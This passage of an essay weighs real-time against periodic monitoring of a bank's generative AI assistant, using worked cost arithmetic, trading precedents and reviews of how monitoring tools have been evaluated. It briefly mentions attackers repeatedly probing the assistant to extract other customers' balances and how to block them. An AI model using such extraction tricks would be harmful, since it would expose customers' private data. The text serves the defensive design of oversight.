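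The bank would also have time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, lists delays of 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for the regulated products in Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* lists the duties in Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some Annex I products. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so a company that makes such a product shouldn't assume it has until 2028.

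Rao and colleagues at NIST call monitoring after deployment crucial but list how often to do it among the open questions. One workshop participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether checks should run on a schedule or in response to particular events, and when an AI feature becomes too minor to need monitoring. Rao and colleagues collected these questions in 2025 and didn't try to answer them.

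### The case for real time

Some harm happens as soon as a customer reads an answer or the system acts. Suppose a woman has missed a connecting flight and asks the assistant whether her card's travel insurance will pay for a new ticket. It wrongly answers yes, and she spends 900 dollars at the airline's desk. An alarm five minutes later would be too late for her, though it may protect the next traveller. Only an in-line check could have helped, and it would have needed the terms of her policy to recognise the mistake.

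Software also repeats its errors. An employee who misremembers a fee might mislead 30 customers before a colleague corrects her, while a faulty system prompt can mislead everyone who asks. This is a good reason to detect faults within minutes or hours, but a weaker reason for in-line checks. When each error does little harm, nearly all the damage comes from later cases, which a quick repair prevents.

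Slow reviews are less useful against attackers, who return to whatever works. Suppose a trick for extracting another customer's balance succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. A script that tries it 1,000 times overnight has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. If the bank's software suspends an account after 20 suspicious attempts, the chance of success from that account falls to 2 per cent, and the attacker would need about 50 accounts to restore the original odds. A weekly review would find the attempts in the logs long after the attacker had gone. But fast blocking also lets the attacker see immediately which messages fail and adjust the next one.

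As the OCC's remark about rare events suggests, periodic reports can also miss rare but serious failures. If the assistant sent a customer's savings to a fraudster in one conversation in a million, that would happen about every ten days at the bank's volume. It would raise a failure rate of 2 per cent to 2.0001 per cent, which nobody would notice. The bank grades 1,000 random conversations a day, or 1 per cent of the total, so its graders would come across such a case about once every three years. Grading more conversations would help only a little, so the bank needs a specific control on payments.

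Supporters of real-time oversight also argue that tests before release cover only a few of the prompts that customers will write. Even if the assistant passes all 500 of the bank's test questions, and those questions are a fair sample of what customers ask, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, or 600 failures a day. The bank therefore has to review live conversations, but not necessarily as they happen. A wrong answer about opening hours, for example, does little harm if a review finds it the next morning.

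### The case against requiring it everywhere

Many faults can't be seen in a single answer. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents whose effects may be "delayed and diffuse", and on incidents where the harm is spread across thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them.

For example, the assistant might suggest an expensive overdraft to 4 per cent of older customers who ask about borrowing and to 3 per cent of younger ones with similar finances. Each suggestion could seem reasonable by itself. To detect the difference with 80 per cent power, the bank needs about 5,300 conversations from each group. If each group has 60 such conversations a day, collecting them takes about three months. A faster dashboard wouldn't shorten the wait, because the bank would still need the same number of conversations.

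Supporters can fairly reply that the bank should run slow reviews as well as fast checks, but both need money and the same few experts. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easiest to find. Engineers who get new charts every second may well spend less time on a question that takes three months to answer.

In-line checks can also hurt the customers they are meant to protect. Suppose a man tells the assistant that somebody is emptying his account and asks it to freeze his card. If a filter mistakes his message for attempted fraud and blocks it, the thief can keep spending while the man waits for an employee. The bank can reduce such errors with a second check, as its two-stage filter did, or by exempting actions that are easy to reverse, such as freezing a card. Adding monitors or making them more sensitive is a poor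 remedy. Naveed and colleagues conclude that this often creates more investigation work without improving the response. They found 19 sources that reported difficulty making such trade-offs, but only nine that addressed it.

Having people read every conversation as it happens would take too many reviewers. The bank handles about 70 conversations a minute. If each takes two minutes to review, about 140 reviewers would have to be working at every moment, day and night, which requires roughly 580 full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that people may not keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring. Software therefore has to do most of the real-time oversight of a large service, with people handling the cases it selects.

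Privacy is another common objection, since full logs of conversations are intrusive, but it applies more strongly to slow monitoring than to real-time checks. An in-line filter can scan a message, record the result and delete the text within a second. A reviewer can compare three months of conversations only if the bank has kept them. Real-time checks create their own privacy problem when an outside company runs them, because that company receives every message.

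The objection I find hardest to dismiss concerns misplaced confidence.

An in-line check can make managers overconfident. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of bad payments. If managers then feel safe enough to let the assistant make ten times as many payments without asking the customer, losses return to where they were. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". A periodic report can also create false confidence, as when a healthy average hides one failing topic, but people rely more on an in-line check because they assume that whatever passed it is safe. The bank can limit this by regularly sending deliberate faults through the check and telling managers what share it missed as well as what share it caught.

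### Does it matter that the model is generative?

Stock trading had real-time controls long before language models were widely used. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to a market. A broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. Surveillance staff must receive reports immediately after each trade, and the broker must review the whole arrangement at least once a year. The rule combines an in-line check, near-real-time monitoring and periodic review, and it applies whether a person or a program places the order. Exchanges and brokers also built kill switches, which cancel a firm's open orders and block new ones.

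The broker Knight Capital's trading failure in August 2012 shows why the limits have to come first. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Before trading began, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the old code on that server began sending unintended orders. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and it lost over 460 million dollars. The software did not include a generative model.

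The trading precedent fits the assistant's payments better than its advice. A payment has an amount and a recipient, so software can compare it with a limit, as it does with a trading order. The bank can therefore copy the traders' controls for payments almost directly. Advice on whether to pay off a credit card has no such number, so those controls can't give the bank a reliable in-line check on it.

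Some generative systems need no real-time oversight. If the bank's employees use a language model to draft letters, and they read and correct every draft before sending it, a monthly review of a sample would probably be enough. The OCC similarly notes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

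A generative model accepts open-ended inputs and its supplier can alter it, so the bank is less certain than with a classical model how often it will fail and in what way. That uncertainty justifies more monitoring and wider safety margins. But how fast the oversight must be depends on what the system can do, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo the result.

### Harm before repair

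A bank can estimate how much speed is worth with a simple formula:

harm before repair = traffic × share affected × harm per case × time to detect and repair

Suppose a fault affects 0.8 per cent of the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations, or 800 a day. If the bank takes a week to detect and repair it, 5,600 conversations are faulty. If it takes an hour, about 33 are. If each faulty conversation costs a customer or the bank 2 dollars on average, the total is 11,200 dollars for the week and about 67 dollars for the hour.

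The table applies the formula to four invented faults. In the second, a broken data feed makes the scorecard treat every missed payment as zero. As a result, the bank wrongly approves 2 per cent of its 10,000 monthly applicants, with an expected loss of 500 dollars on each wrong approval.

| Fault | Cases | Harm per case | Repair after a week | Repair after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant quotes a wrong fee | 800 a day | $2 | $11,200 | $67 |
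| The scorecard misses a borrower's late payments | 6.7 a day | $500 | $23,300 | $139 |
| An employee overlooks an error in a drafted letter | 1 a day | $20 | $140 | Under $1 |
| The assistant sends a house deposit to a fraudster | One | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

With these figures, a week's delay costs twice as much for the scorecard as for the assistant's wrong fee, even though the scorecard handles far fewer cases. The bank could detect the broken feed quickly and cheaply. Fifty applications arrive in under four hours, and since one applicant in five normally has a missed payment, the chance that 50 in a row have none is about 1 in 70,000.

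The house deposit is an exception. Monitoring after the event, however fast, can only protect later customers, and this single payment costs more than four weeks of wrong fees. If the payment is irreversible, the bank needs a limit or a confirmation screen that works before the money leaves.

If a fault like the wrong fee occurs four times a year, replacing a weekly check with an hourly one saves about 44,500 dollars a year. Replacing the hourly check with a perfect in-line check would save at most another 270 dollars. A filter that wrongly blocks 500 customers a day, at the same 2 dollars each, would cost 365,000 dollars a year. Even if a second check reduced the wrong blocks to ten a day, they would still cost 7,300 dollars a year.

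The result is different for a fault that cannot be repaired. If the assistant always gets 0.8 per cent of its answers wrong, the errors cost 1,600 dollars a day. An in-line check that catches half of them saves 800 dollars a day, far more than the 20 dollars lost by wrongly blocking ten answers. A rule that compares quoted fees with the price list would be better still, because it costs almost nothing and rarely blocks a correct answer.

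Detection and repair both take time, and a bank can easily spend money on speeding up the wrong one. Suppose it takes a day to detect a fault and two days to fix it, and 2,400 conversations are faulty in that time. Detecting the fault in five minutes would reduce the number to about 1,600. Still taking a day to detect it but rolling back within half an hour would reduce the number to about 820. Repairs can be slow because someone first has to find the cause, and finding it is the most frequently reported challenge in the review by Naveed and colleagues.

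Random variation also limits how quickly a fault can be detected. If the normal failure rate is 2 per cent and a fault raises it to 2.8, the bank has to grade about 2,700 conversations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, even with a perfect grader and an exactly known normal rate. That would take nearly 40 minutes if the bank graded every conversation, or almost three days at the current 1,000 a day. A narrower measurement is much faster. If the fault affects only answers about fees, which make up a twentieth of conversations, it makes about one in six of them wrong, and grading a few dozen would reveal it.

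The harm per case is usually the least certain number in the formula, and it can change the decision. If the faulty answers concern mortgages and cost 200 dollars each instead of 2, an hour's delay costs about 6,700 dollars and a week's delay more than a million. The bank should therefore try a low and a high estimate before choosing a speed. Some harms don't belong in the formula, because no number of correct answers compensates for them. For example, the assistant might reveal a customer's transactions to her violent former husband. The bank should prevent this by blocking the assistant from opening other people's accounts.

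These inputs resemble the factors in the OCC's framework. Morrison Foerster's summary lists potential consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume as reasons for more or less human involvement.

### Has anyone shown that it works?

Few researchers or companies have tested monitoring under real conditions. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool, but only nine evaluated it in live production, and eight of these are academic publications. Another 24 report offline or controlled evaluations. The remaining 45 have no formal evaluation, and 42 of them come from outside the academic literature.

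The evidence on generative AI is particularly thin, since 46 of its 50 sources are non-academic. Many vendors offer adoption figures instead of test results. Coralogix claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and Superwise claims to have monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Sentry reports that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its product, and cites 20 to 30 per cent faster incident resolution. Resolution speed is at least a relevant outcome, but Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation behind the figure.

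One of the cited live evaluations covers Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an in-line check for a generative model, but even that one couldn't show how many harmful requests the classifiers missed.

Neither the popularity of real-time monitoring nor the lack of evaluations proves whether it prevents harm. Sceptics also have no comparable evidence that weekly or quarterly reviews catch the faults of generative systems in time.

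Some claims need less evidence than others. If the bank's software rejects every payment above 200 dollars that the customer hasn't confirmed, it is clear how this limits losses, and ordinary software tests can establish whether the rule works. But whether a model judge improves the assistant's answers by checking them in-line depends on how many errors it catches, how many good answers it blocks and how customers react, and the bank can only find that out by measuring.

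The bank could test in a day whether an in-line answer check reduces common errors. It could randomly assign half its customers to the check, monitor the other half only after the event, and keep the payment limits for everyone. To detect a fall in wrong answers from 2 to 1.5 per cent, it would need about 11,000 accurately graded conversations from each group, and each group has 50,000 a day.

The same method is impractical for the one-in-a-million disaster, because detecting even a halving of its frequency would take about 94 million conversations. That is more than two and a half years of the bank's traffic, and customers would lose their savings in the meantime. For rare events, the bank has to introduce faults itself. Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately causing failures, such as corrupted data or incorrect tool use, and measuring how long the monitoring takes to detect them and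 whether it identifies the cause. In a copy of the service with simulated accounts, the bank could attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments in an afternoon and count how many get through.
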